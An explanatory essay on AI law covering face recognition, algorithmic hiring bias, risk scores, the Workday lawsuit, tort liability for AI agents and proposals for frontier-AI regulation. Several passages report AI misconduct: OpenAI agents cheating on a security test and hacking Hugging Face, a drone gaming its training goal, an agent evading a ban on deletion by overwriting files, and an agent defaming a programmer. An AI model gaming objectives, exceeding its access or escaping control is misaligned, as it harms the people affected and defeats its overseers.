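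Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016) estimated that more than 117 million American adults, a little under half, were in a database that police could search by face. Most had never been arrested and were included because they had a driver's license. At least 26 states gave police access to such photos, according to Undark (2017). The estimate counts the people police could search for and does not measure how often police ran searches. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* later raised the estimate to potentially more than 133 million.

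The evidence on racial error was thinner, coming mainly from a 2012 study with an FBI co-author that found three commercial algorithms 5% to 10% less accurate on Black faces than on white ones. Garvie and colleagues also argued that because police arrest Black people at higher rates, mug shot databases contain a disproportionate number of them, so the software will mistakenly match them more often even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

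The face recognition vendor ROC (2019) criticized the report for relying on a single source. ROC found that the 20 most accurate algorithms in federal tests identified Black men better than any other group, and that the median gap between the best and worst groups was only 0.3%. Three months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a test of 189 algorithms. Scientific American reported that many of them were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one.

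A face recognition system can be nearly equally accurate for two racial groups and still make far more false matches in one of them. Suppose it wrongly matches one white stranger in 10,000 and one Black stranger in 1,000. Its accuracy is 99.99% for the first group and 99.9% for the second, but its false match rate is ten times higher for the second. False matches can put innocent people in jail. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026, mostly of Black people. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since defendants may never learn that software identified them.

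The report included a model law that would let police search mug shots only when they suspected a particular person of a crime. They could search driver's license photos only for serious offenses, and only with a court order based on probable cause. The law would restrict live scanning of crowds to emergencies, ban tracking people for their politics or religion, and require audits and public reporting.

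According to the Georgetown Law Center on Privacy & Technology, a Maryland legislator quickly introduced a bill based on the report. The bill failed, but in 2024 Maryland limited police searches to listed serious crimes and barred officers from making an arrest based on a match alone. San Francisco had banned police use in 2019. Maine came closest to the model in 2021, with a law that forbids most government uses and requires probable cause of a serious crime for the rest. Many groups were campaigning on the issue by then, so Georgetown was not solely responsible for these laws, but its count gave legislators a concrete practice to regulate.

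### Discrimination without intent

Face recognition errors are fairly easy to identify because the man in the photograph either is or isn't the suspect. A hiring program's rejections can't be checked this way, since nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), published in Berkeley's *California Law Review*, explained how such a program can discriminate without anyone intending it. The paper is about data mining, in which software finds patterns in old records and uses them to make predictions.

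A company that wants software to find good employees must first choose a target variable, the measurable outcome that the software will predict. "Good" isn't measurable, so the company might choose whether a person stays for at least a year. If women have been leaving sooner because their managers treat them badly, the software will rate men higher. If the company had chosen sales instead, software trained on the same records might have rated women higher.

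The training data can be faulty too. Software that learns from managers' old ratings treats their prejudices as facts about the workers. St George's, a London medical school, built an admissions program on its staff's past decisions, and the program marked down women and applicants with foreign-sounding names. When a group seldom appears in the records, the software has too few examples to judge its members well.

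Then the company selects features, the facts about each applicant that the software can use. The name of a college is cheap to collect, but an employer learns little from it about any one graduate. If capable Black students are less likely to attend famous colleges, software that relies on college names will underrate them. An interview or a work sample might correct this but would cost more.

Deleting race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other facts act as proxies for it, as a home address can in a segregated city. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls these proxies "redundant encodings" and finds no obvious point at which a correlation with race becomes worrying. Some of them may predict performance, so removing them all could make the employer's program worse. An employer who wants to discriminate can also use any of these steps to hide it.

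The usual legal claim would be disparate impact under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

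Barocas and Selbst thought that data mining would often pass the second step. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and a general intelligence test, because neither had much to do with job performance. Data mining rarely fails in that way, since the software looks for whatever correlates with the target. If an employer may legitimately want workers who stay a year, it can show that its program predicts who will. The correlation may be real and still result from bad treatment. At the third step, the worker would have to propose a better program, usually without the data needed to build one.

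They found reform difficult as well, partly because American discrimination law aims both to stop decision-makers from classifying people by race and to improve the position of groups that have suffered discrimination. To fix a biased program, its designers may have to consider race, which serves the second aim but conflicts with the first.

### The four-fifths rule

A worker must first show that a disparate impact exists. The usual starting point is the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. An investigator divides each group's pass rate by the pass rate of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

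Suppose a résumé screen passes 60 of 100 men and 36 of 90 women. The women's pass rate, 40%, is two-thirds of the men's 60%, which is below the four-fifths threshold for adverse impact. Eight more women would have had to pass for the screen to meet the threshold.

The ratio alone doesn't rule out chance. Here the gap is about 2.75 standard errors, and if men and women had the same chance of passing, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. But a screen that passed 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women would have the same ratio, and that gap could easily be due to chance. A screen can also meet the threshold when chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, as when it passes 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women, a ratio of 0.9.

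A low ratio doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, because it doesn't show intent or cause, and the employer may have a good defense. An employer with a ratio above 0.8 can still be sued, since courts can rely on other statistics.

### Pretrial risk scores

Much of Harvard's work on algorithmic discrimination has concerned software that estimates whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. In November 2017, Zittrain and other researchers from Harvard and MIT wrote to warn Massachusetts legislators, who were considering such tools, about the risks of adopting them. By then there was a fierce dispute about what makes a score fair.

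The news organization ProPublica started the debate over racial bias in COMPAS, the software at issue in *Loomis*, when it analyzed the software's scores in Broward County, Florida, in 2016. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high score meant nearly the same thing for both races, since about 60% of the higher-risk defendants in each group were arrested again.

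Mathematicians soon showed that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both definitions if the groups have different rearrest rates. Suppose police later rearrest 500 of the 1,000 defendants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. Suppose also that in each group, the score flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
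| Later rearrested | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Share of people not rearrested whom the score flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. If judges release everyone who isn't flagged, they release 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, so the score would fail the four-fifths rule too. Changing the threshold for one group could equalize the false alarm rates, but then a flag would indicate a different level of risk in each group.

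Someone has to choose, and the choice depends on the harm a mistake would do. If a mistake means jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, false alarms seem to matter most. The score predicts arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol, so part of the gap between the groups may come from policing rather than crime.

In 2018 Chelsea Barabas of MIT, Zittrain and three colleagues argued in *Interventions over Predictions* that this debate had neglected the purpose of the scores. They wanted courts to use data to find out why people get into trouble and what would help. For example, if many defendants miss court because they forget the date, a text reminder may help more than a better forecast.

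Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and elsewhere also tested whether scores change decisions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose which cases came to the judge with a risk score. Preliminary results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on existing racial differences. If judges ignore the scores, a biased score does less damage, but a good one does little to correct the judges' own biases. The trial covered only one county, and judges elsewhere may defer more to the scores.

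### The Workday lawsuit and federal policy

*Mobley v. Workday* is the most important current test of how disparate impact law applies to AI. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). He says that Workday's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs. Workday objected that it sells software and does not hire anyone for its customers. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, a position the EEOC had supported when Burrows was chair.

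In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes on claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked her to reject those classes and to break up the existing age group. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

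Workday mainly disputes causation, saying there is no evidence that its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. Employers choose whether to switch the AI features on, and the plaintiffs reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had done so as from nearly 500 that had not, Bot Mutiny reports. That comparison is awkward for the plaintiffs but not decisive, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. Similar complaints about both groups therefore reveal little about how often each group rejected or ignored applicants. Applicants also can't see whether a program scored them, so they must rely on records held by Workday and its customers.

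While the case has moved forward, the federal government has withdrawn its support for disparate impact claims. The EEOC removed its guidance on AI and disparate impact from its website in January 2025. That April, Executive Order 14281 made disparate impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and in September the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

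The Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets law for the executive branch, made the legal argument in June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The office's main concern is that employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to avoid it. New Haven, Connecticut, did so when it discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related.

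The worry about quotas is legitimate, but the remedy leaves very little of the law in place. Barocas and Selbst already thought that most data mining would pass the business-necessity test. If any plausible connection to the job is enough, it is hard to imagine a predictive program failing. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former EEOC leaders replied that the office had relied heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined.

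The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, so private suits can continue. It also doesn't address age discrimination, which matters to the 15,000 people in the Workday case. But agencies have acted on the opinion. The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its hiring rules in July, according to the law firm NT Lakis. National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to rescind them in November, effective January 2027, but the agency does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December. Rescission would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the four-fifths rule, though lawyers and statisticians could still apply it.

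Some states are instead tightening their rules. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. According to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, though the applicant still has to prove discrimination.

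### Auditing software and auditing people

Despite the attention to software, some scholars think discrimination is harder to detect in human decisions. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019), co-written by the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, argues that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often can't tell whether anyone discriminated. An investigator can't rerun a job interview with a different applicant, but can give a program the same résumé a thousand times, changing one detail each time.

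Software can also be easier to correct than human judgment. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that selected patients for extra medical care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, and because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, it underestimated Black patients' needs. Cost was the kind of badly chosen target variable that Barocas and Selbst had described. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to include health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%, more than any training course for doctors would be likely to achieve.

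The objection is right about what software makes possible, but someone with access to the program and the right data has to do the audit. In the Workday case, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. New York City has required independent bias audits of many hiring programs since 2023, but *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Some of the others may not have used a covered program, and the law largely leaves employers to decide whether they do. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed to stop collecting the reports in which employers count their staff by race and sex.

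Researchers can sometimes measure racial disparities without data on race. The Internal Revenue Service doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Stanford researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods and found disparities in the agency's audits. They could do this because the agency gave them access to its records, whereas a rejected job applicant can usually get an employer's records only by suing.

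## Liability: paying for harm after it happens

Derek Mobley could sue Workday because Congress had banned discrimination in hiring. Usually no such statute covers a person whose files are deleted by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone with little supervision, often by sending messages, spending money or changing files. That person may not need a statute, because tort law, which American judges have developed case by case, lets victims sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury.

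### The case for private law

Courts can hear a negligence claim against an AI developer under existing tort law, as Lawfare pointed out while California was considering an AI safety bill. Some in the industry had assumed otherwise. After ChatGPT came out, two research organizations, Carnegie and the RAND Corporation, hosted a conference in Palo Alto because they worried that developers were neglecting safety. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, recalled in Consumer Finance Monitor's podcast interview *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) that he was there to tell developers "you're subject to tort liability right now".

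A legislature writing rules for AI has to guess what will go wrong, while a judge has to decide only one case, after the harm has happened, with evidence from logs, internal emails and expert witnesses. Later judges can extend the decision, narrow it or abandon it. Strict products liability developed this way. The American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which are summaries of case law that courts often follow. Geistfeld estimates that strict products liability took up about 14 pages of the second Restatement of torts; after three more decades of cases, it filled a volume of more than 300 pages.

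Liability also puts the cost on those best able to prevent the harm. A developer knows more than any regulator about how its agent fails, and having to pay for those failures gives it a reason to use that knowledge. It can also choose the cheapest fix. The drawback is that courts develop rules only after someone has been hurt and sued, and AI changes a great deal in the three decades that can take.

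### An agent that deletes a bakery's records

Suppose a bookkeeping firm licenses an AI agent to merge duplicate files. The agent's developer built it on a model from an AI lab. The agent deletes seven years of a bakery's accounts, including the backups, and the bakery spends $30,000 reconstructing them.

To win in negligence, the bakery must show that the firm owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the agent does 10,000 of these jobs a year and wrongly deletes a client's records in one of every 2,000, causing a $30,000 loss each time. That makes five accidents and $150,000 in losses a year. Having an employee approve each deletion would cost $2 a job, or $20,000 a year, and prevent four of the five accidents,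 saving $120,000. Skipping this step is therefore careless. If the firm does take it, the client in the fifth accident bears the loss under negligence, whereas under strict liability the firm would pay.

Causation is harder to prove. If approval prevents 80% of accidents, it would more likely than not have saved the bakery's records, which is enough in a civil case. If it prevents only 40%, it is still worth requiring, since it costs $20,000 and saves $60,000. But every victim would lose in court, because each could show only a 40% chance that approval would have helped. The firm could therefore skip approval every year and never pay damages. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but courts have mostly kept that rule to medical cases.

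Geistfeld expects causation to be among the most contentious issues in AI cases and compares these cases to suits over drugs that slightly raise everyone's risk of an illness. If nobody can ever prove causation, he argues, the developer in effect has no duty. But he doesn't want to excuse plaintiffs from proving causation just because it is difficult.

The firm would have a weak defense if it argued that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because the bakery needs to show only that the general kind of accident was foreseeable. Accidental deletion is an obvious risk of software that can delete files. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains that a California law, AB 316, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defense.

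The firm can still blame the developer for leaving out an approval step, and the developer can blame the firm for giving the agent access to the backups. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes the same problem in a case where an agent makes a mistaken purchase from an airline, and the company deploying the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented it. Courts can divide damages by fault, but the bakery may have to pay for a lawsuit against several companies to find out what happened.

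The bakery's biggest problems may be unrelated to AI. Negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. The bakery also probably agreed to terms that cap the firm's liability. Courts rejected such disclaimers for physical products in the mid-twentieth century, but Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* notes that they still protect software companies.

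Products liability would let the bakery sue the developer even though the two have no contract. The bakery must prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss. The first point used to be simple because products were physical objects. Geistfeld thinks that tangibility mattered because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into the object, so a court can judge the object without examining the manufacturer's conduct. By that reasoning, an agent that runs the same way for every customer looks like a product, while one that the developer monitors and adjusts daily looks more like a service, and the bakery would again have to rely on a negligence claim.

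To prove a defective design, the bakery would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative, such as an agent that can't touch backups. That may require an expert and access to the developer's records. Some courts also let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that normally happens only if something is wrong with it. An agent that erases files it was told to merge might qualify. But the rule against recovering purely financial losses applies here too.

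Under the law of agency, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a human clerk had deleted the accounts, the bakery would have to prove only that the clerk was careless. This rule is hard to apply to software because the ALI's Restatement of agency says that an agent must be a person and treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The court also has no employee's wrongdoing to attribute to the firm.

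*The Phantom Agent*, an article on Stanford Law School's website, argues that courts can get past this. Judges have long inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes, as they do with corporations, so they can attribute an AI system's conduct to an identifiable person or company without deciding whether the system has a mind. Geistfeld tentatively suggests that an AI agent doing a person's job among other people might have to meet the standard of a careful person. A court could then ask whether a careful clerk would have checked before deleting seven years of accounts, without needing to know why the software deleted them. This would be the bakery's easiest route, although the firm's contract might still cap the damages.

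### The people behind the software

Balkin at Yale has argued for more than a decade that the law should concentrate on the people using these machines. *The Path of Robotics Law* (Balkin 2015) begins with the problem of how to divide rights and responsibilities among people when something nonhuman causes harm. Many people may have worked on the software, and its behavior may surprise all of them. Lawrence Lessig had written that "code is law", meaning that software constrains what people can do. Balkin replied that with robots, "Code is lawless", because their behavior can depart from what people planned.

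Balkin also described a "substitution effect", in which people use robots in place of living things and are tempted to treat the robots as persons for some purposes and as tools for others. In a 2017 article, *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, he called the mistake of imagining a little person inside the machine the "homunculus fallacy". He wanted the law to impose duties on the companies that operate algorithms, including a duty not to push the burdens of their use onto the public.

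Many other rules depend on what someone intended. A senator who sues for defamation, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a chatbot invents a bribery conviction for the senator, its developer may never have heard of the claim, and the chatbot arguably knows nothing. The developer could then escape liability because no human had the required state of mind.

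Ian Ayres, also a Yale law professor, and Balkin addressed this in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) by proposing to judge AI programs by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. A court could presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or could require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Ayres and Balkin argued that the defamation rule exists to keep people from being frightened out of public debate, and that software can't be frightened. This is persuasive about the software, but a company that fears lawsuits can make its chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all, which would deprive readers of true statements as well as false ones.

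An objective standard also needs a point of comparison. If human clerks wrongly deleted records in one of every 500 jobs, they would cause 20 accidents a year where the agent causes five. Someone who judged only the bakery's accident would probably call the agent careless, while someone who looked at the whole year might call it an improvement over the clerks. The first approach compensates more victims, and the second is less likely to discourage firms from adopting a safer system.

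### Court orders and software

Besides ordering compensation, a court can punish a defendant or issue an injunction, which orders the defendant to do something or stop doing it. In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey of Stanford argued that these other remedies work poorly on machines. People obey injunctions partly because they fear being held in contempt, and punishment works through fear, shame or the wish to keep one's money. A robot has none of these motives unless someone programs in a substitute.

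Their opening example was a drone that engineers were training to fly to the center of a circle. It improved for a while, then began flying out of the circle. Whenever it had left the circle in earlier tests, someone had switched it off and carried it back inside, so the drone had learned that leaving was a good way to get back to the center. The engineers had given it a clear goal and still got behavior they didn't want.

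A judge who ordered the bookkeeping firm to ensure its agent never deleted client records again could face the same difficulty. If the developer penalized deletions in training, the agent might learn to overwrite the files with blank pages. Lemley and Casey recognized that the judge would be ordering the owner or designer to act, but they may not know how to produce the required behavior. They may also have done nothing blameworthy, in which case punishing them makes little sense. Shutting the agent down, which Lemley and Casey called the "robot death penalty", would stop the deletions, but every client would lose a useful service.

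Simpler court orders avoid much of this difficulty. A judge could order the firm to require an employee's approval before any software deletes records, and could check compliance from the logs. This limits what the agent can do, so nobody has to work out how to change what it has learned.

### Pomeranians and wolves

Balkin's approach requires a person or company to hold responsible. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School and adviser to the Berkman Klein Center, has concentrated on cases where there may be none. In Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock explains the idea with dogs: someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. With Zittrain and Josh Joseph, the center's chief AI scientist, he sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated", a term that covers both whether someone is responsible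 for an agent and whether anyone can control it. The table draws on his examples and those in Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*

| Class | Danger | Owner | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | An airline's chatbot offers a discount that the airline won't honor | The airline |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | Software ranks emergency room patients by urgency | The hospital or the manufacturer |
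| Fox | Low | No | An agent spreads false rumors about a programmer who rejected its code | Usually nobody, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet | Nobody a court can easily reach |

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

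The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI* page lists the framework's release on November 20, 2026, along with a "New Charter of the AI Forest", named after England's 1217 Charter of the Forest. Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and co-authors develop the proposal in a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026). They would give each owned agent a "digital collar", an identification system that shows what the agent can do and who is responsible for it. A bank's website could then refuse any agent without a collar. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a kind of corporation that a victim could sue, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. They think some of these agents may choose to do this because network restrictions would otherwise shut them out.

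The collar is the more practical half. It would help victims tell which agent did the damage, which can be hard because, as *How to Count AIs* describes, an agent can copy, split or merge. Kevin Werbach, who also thinks that tort, contract and agency law can't close the gap alone, proposes a registration system in *Agents, Inc*. But a collar won't help with agents whose owners don't comply, unless enough websites turn those agents away.

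Incorporation is riskier because if the bookkeeping firm could turn its agent into a separate company with $10,000 in assets, the bakery might recover only a third of its loss while the firm kept the profits. The abstract limits incorporation to agents with no identifiable principal, so it is important to stop owners from hiding their identity. The insurance requirement would also have to match the harm an agent could plausibly do.

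Treating ownership and control as the same thing also causes problems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Farrar offers this as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents were out of control, but they had an owner, so Hugging Face would have known whom to sue. For now, most injured people, like the bakery, can find a defendant but have trouble proving their case.

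### The chatbot suits

The first major group of tort suits over these models concerns chatbots and their users' mental health. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to a chatbot on the company's app, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go forward, including negligence and products liability. She treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

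That ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. The families avoided a trial, but no court decided whether the app was defective or caused the death. If developers settle the strongest cases, courts will learn from the facts more slowly than defenders of private law expect.

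Other families have sued OpenAI, including those of Adam Raine, a California teenager, and Zane Shamblin, a recent college graduate in Texas. Proving causation is a central difficulty because courts traditionally treated suicide as the victim's own act, not as the result of someone else's negligence. The families have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the deaths and that OpenAI should have foreseen the harm. In the Raine case, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the teenager had misused it in violation of its terms.

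In the spring of 2026, juries also returned verdicts in suits over addictive social media. Geistfeld noted that newspapers described these as products liability cases about defective algorithms. Earlier social media decisions had treated complaints about content as negligence claims and complaints about its delivery as products liability claims. Geistfeld doubts that this distinction will work for AI, because everything a model produces is information.

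### The American Law Institute's project

In 2024, the ALI began a project on civil liability for AI to give courts better guidance. Geistfeld leads the project and is drafting it with Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School. Because there are too few AI cases to summarize, they are writing principles, which apply existing tort law to situations that courts haven't yet decided. About 60 advisers, including the chief lawyers of leading AI labs, review the drafts.

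The draft starts from the position that ordinary tort law applies to AI and that anyone who distributes a model or system must take reasonable care. It assigns duties according to what each company can control. For instance, only the lab that trains a model can choose its original training data, while a company that sells a product built on the model may be the only one able to monitor how customers use it. Geistfeld believes some narrow strict liability rules will probably be necessary where nobody can explain a system's behavior.

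This would not help the bakery much at first. The project is limited to bodily injury and property damage, according to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and it has postponed work on the liability of users, such as the bookkeeping firm, whose use of AI harms someone else. The advisers were lukewarm about the first attempt to separate products from services, and Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan rewrote it before a meeting planned for June 2026. The full project will easily take a decade, Geistfeld said, though courts may cite drafts sooner.

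In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes two changes to negligence law that might help the bakery. The first would allow claims for financial or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a person committing a serious wrong would. The second would let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves that way or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect. He prefers negligence to broad strict liability partly because negligence takes account of public benefits that the developer isn't paid for.

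Even so, Ramakrishnan doesn't think liability is enough. A developer that investigates its model's dangers may produce evidence that a plaintiff later uses against it, so the prospect of lawsuits can discourage it from looking. He therefore wants government or independent experts to check developers' safety work in advance. Liability also fails when the harm is too large for any company to pay, a problem the law professor Gabriel Weil has tried to solve with punitive damages.

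Zittrain expects the companies to seek relief from liability as well. A 1996 federal law protects internet platforms from most claims over what their users post. In *Harvard Law Professor Explains the AI Battle Between Tech and Government*, a 2026 interview in Harvard Magazine, he predicted that model makers would argue, as the platforms did, that they couldn't afford to run their models if they were responsible for everything the models produced, and that society would lose the benefits.

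He doubted that AI companies could describe a model's output as somebody else's content. The company's own system produces it, and when authors sue for copyright infringement, AI companies generally reply that their models transform the books they learn from into something new. That defense is difficult to reconcile with telling another court that the output belongs to third parties. But the argument about cost doesn't depend on who wrote the output, so the companies could take it to Congress even if they lost in court.

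## Frontier risk: law that acts before harm

The bakery can sue because its accounts are already gone, and money can repair most of the damage. If a frontier model helped someone start a pandemic, a lawsuit could not undo the deaths, and no company could pay for them. Some legal scholars therefore want the law to apply earlier, while a developer can still fix, delay or abandon a model.

Supporters of law that acts before harm regard it as an ordinary part of government. A utility needs a license before it runs a nuclear reactor, and a drug company must show that a pill is safe before selling it. In both cases outsiders can't easily judge the danger, and a mistake could hurt many people who never agreed to the risk. The same is true of frontier models, which are also harder to recall because anyone with a copy can make another.

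### Two early proposals

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016), one of the first detailed plans, was written by a lawyer in private practice. It distinguished two ways of losing control of a machine. In a loss of local control, the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, as happened with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In a loss of general control, nobody can direct it, which would be especially dangerous if the system's goals differed from the public's. Scherer borrowed an example from a standard AI textbook, in which a machine told to minimize human suffering decides that the best way is to have no humans. He wrote that the law would have to act in advance if such systems proved to be more than a theoretical possibility.

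Even so, his proposal would let companies sell unapproved systems. Congress would create an agency to certify AI as safe. A company seeking a certificate would hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. It would consider the risk of physical harm, the system's goals and whether people could keep control of it. Anyone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, and if all the companies responsible were insolvent, the agency would cover the shortfall from a fund. Companies that sold uncertified systems would face strict liability, and a victim could collect the full damages from any company in the chain.

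Strict liability for uncertified systems gives companies a reason to apply for certification. Suppose a system causes $10 million in injuries a year, and the victims could prove negligence for $3 million of it. A certificate would save the companies $7 million a year, because they would be liable only for negligence. But strict liability adds little pressure when the harm is so large that a company couldn't pay the damages under either rule. Scherer acknowledged that mandatory approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

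In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed an agency for algorithms modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. The agency would sort algorithms into five types, from programs that follow fixed instructions to systems that can improve themselves. It would ignore most algorithms and concentrate on those that are opaque, complex and dangerous. For some uses, a company would need approval before selling its product, and the agency could attach conditions, such as allowing a self-driving system only on highways.

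One of the sample approval standards Tutt suggested would require a self-driving car to show, with 95% confidence, that it would be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012. If fatal accidents happen at random at that rate, the chance of driving *m* hundred million miles without one is e^(−1.13*m*). That chance falls to 5% when *m* is about 2.65, so even a car with no fatal accidents would need roughly 265 million miles to pass.

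The test is expensive but possible, because cars crash often enough to give the agency a rate for comparison. No such rate exists for pandemics that a model helped to cause, and no regulator could let pandemics happen to measure it. An agency dealing with frontier risk would have to test for dangerous abilities instead, for example by checking whether a model can guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen.

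Tutt was a visiting fellow at Yale's Information Society Project, one of the law school centers, when he published *The New Speech* in 2014. In *An FDA for Algorithms*, he thanked Balkin and the participants in "Unlocking the Black Box", a 2016 Yale conference that the project ran, according to its *Call for Abstracts*. The conference was about algorithmic accountability in the professions, a subject much closer to the centers' usual work than self-improving machines. By the time *An FDA for Algorithms* appeared, Tutt was working at the Justice Department.

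Neither proposal had much of a following at first. Scherer thought legal scholars had been silent partly because the usual tools looked unsuitable. AI software is harder to inspect than a reactor because people can write it anywhere. On one day in April 2015, nine people in at least four countries made 19 changes to a free machine-learning library. *Is Effective Regulation of AI Possible?*, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' commentary on Scherer's article, added that law usually lags behind technology and that some leading AI developers were libertarians. Others doubted that the FDA was the right model even for medicine. Price (2017), in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine*, wanted the agency to make developers disclose how their medical algorithms work, so that hospitals and insurers could help evaluate them.

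Tutt's history of the FDA suggests a further reason. Congress gave the agency power to review new drugs in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous antifreeze ingredient had killed more than 100 people, most of them children. Congress tightened the rules for clinical trials after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children worldwide. Tutt wanted Congress to act before AI caused a disaster, but in his account disasters had moved Congress to act, and in 2017 AI had not caused one.

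Scherer correctly expected the biggest advances in AI to come from firms that regulators could easily find, because large companies were investing heavily in it (Google had paid $500 million for the research company DeepMind in 2014). This makes it practical to regulate the training of frontier models, but not to control copies of a model once a company has published it.

### The 2024 research agenda

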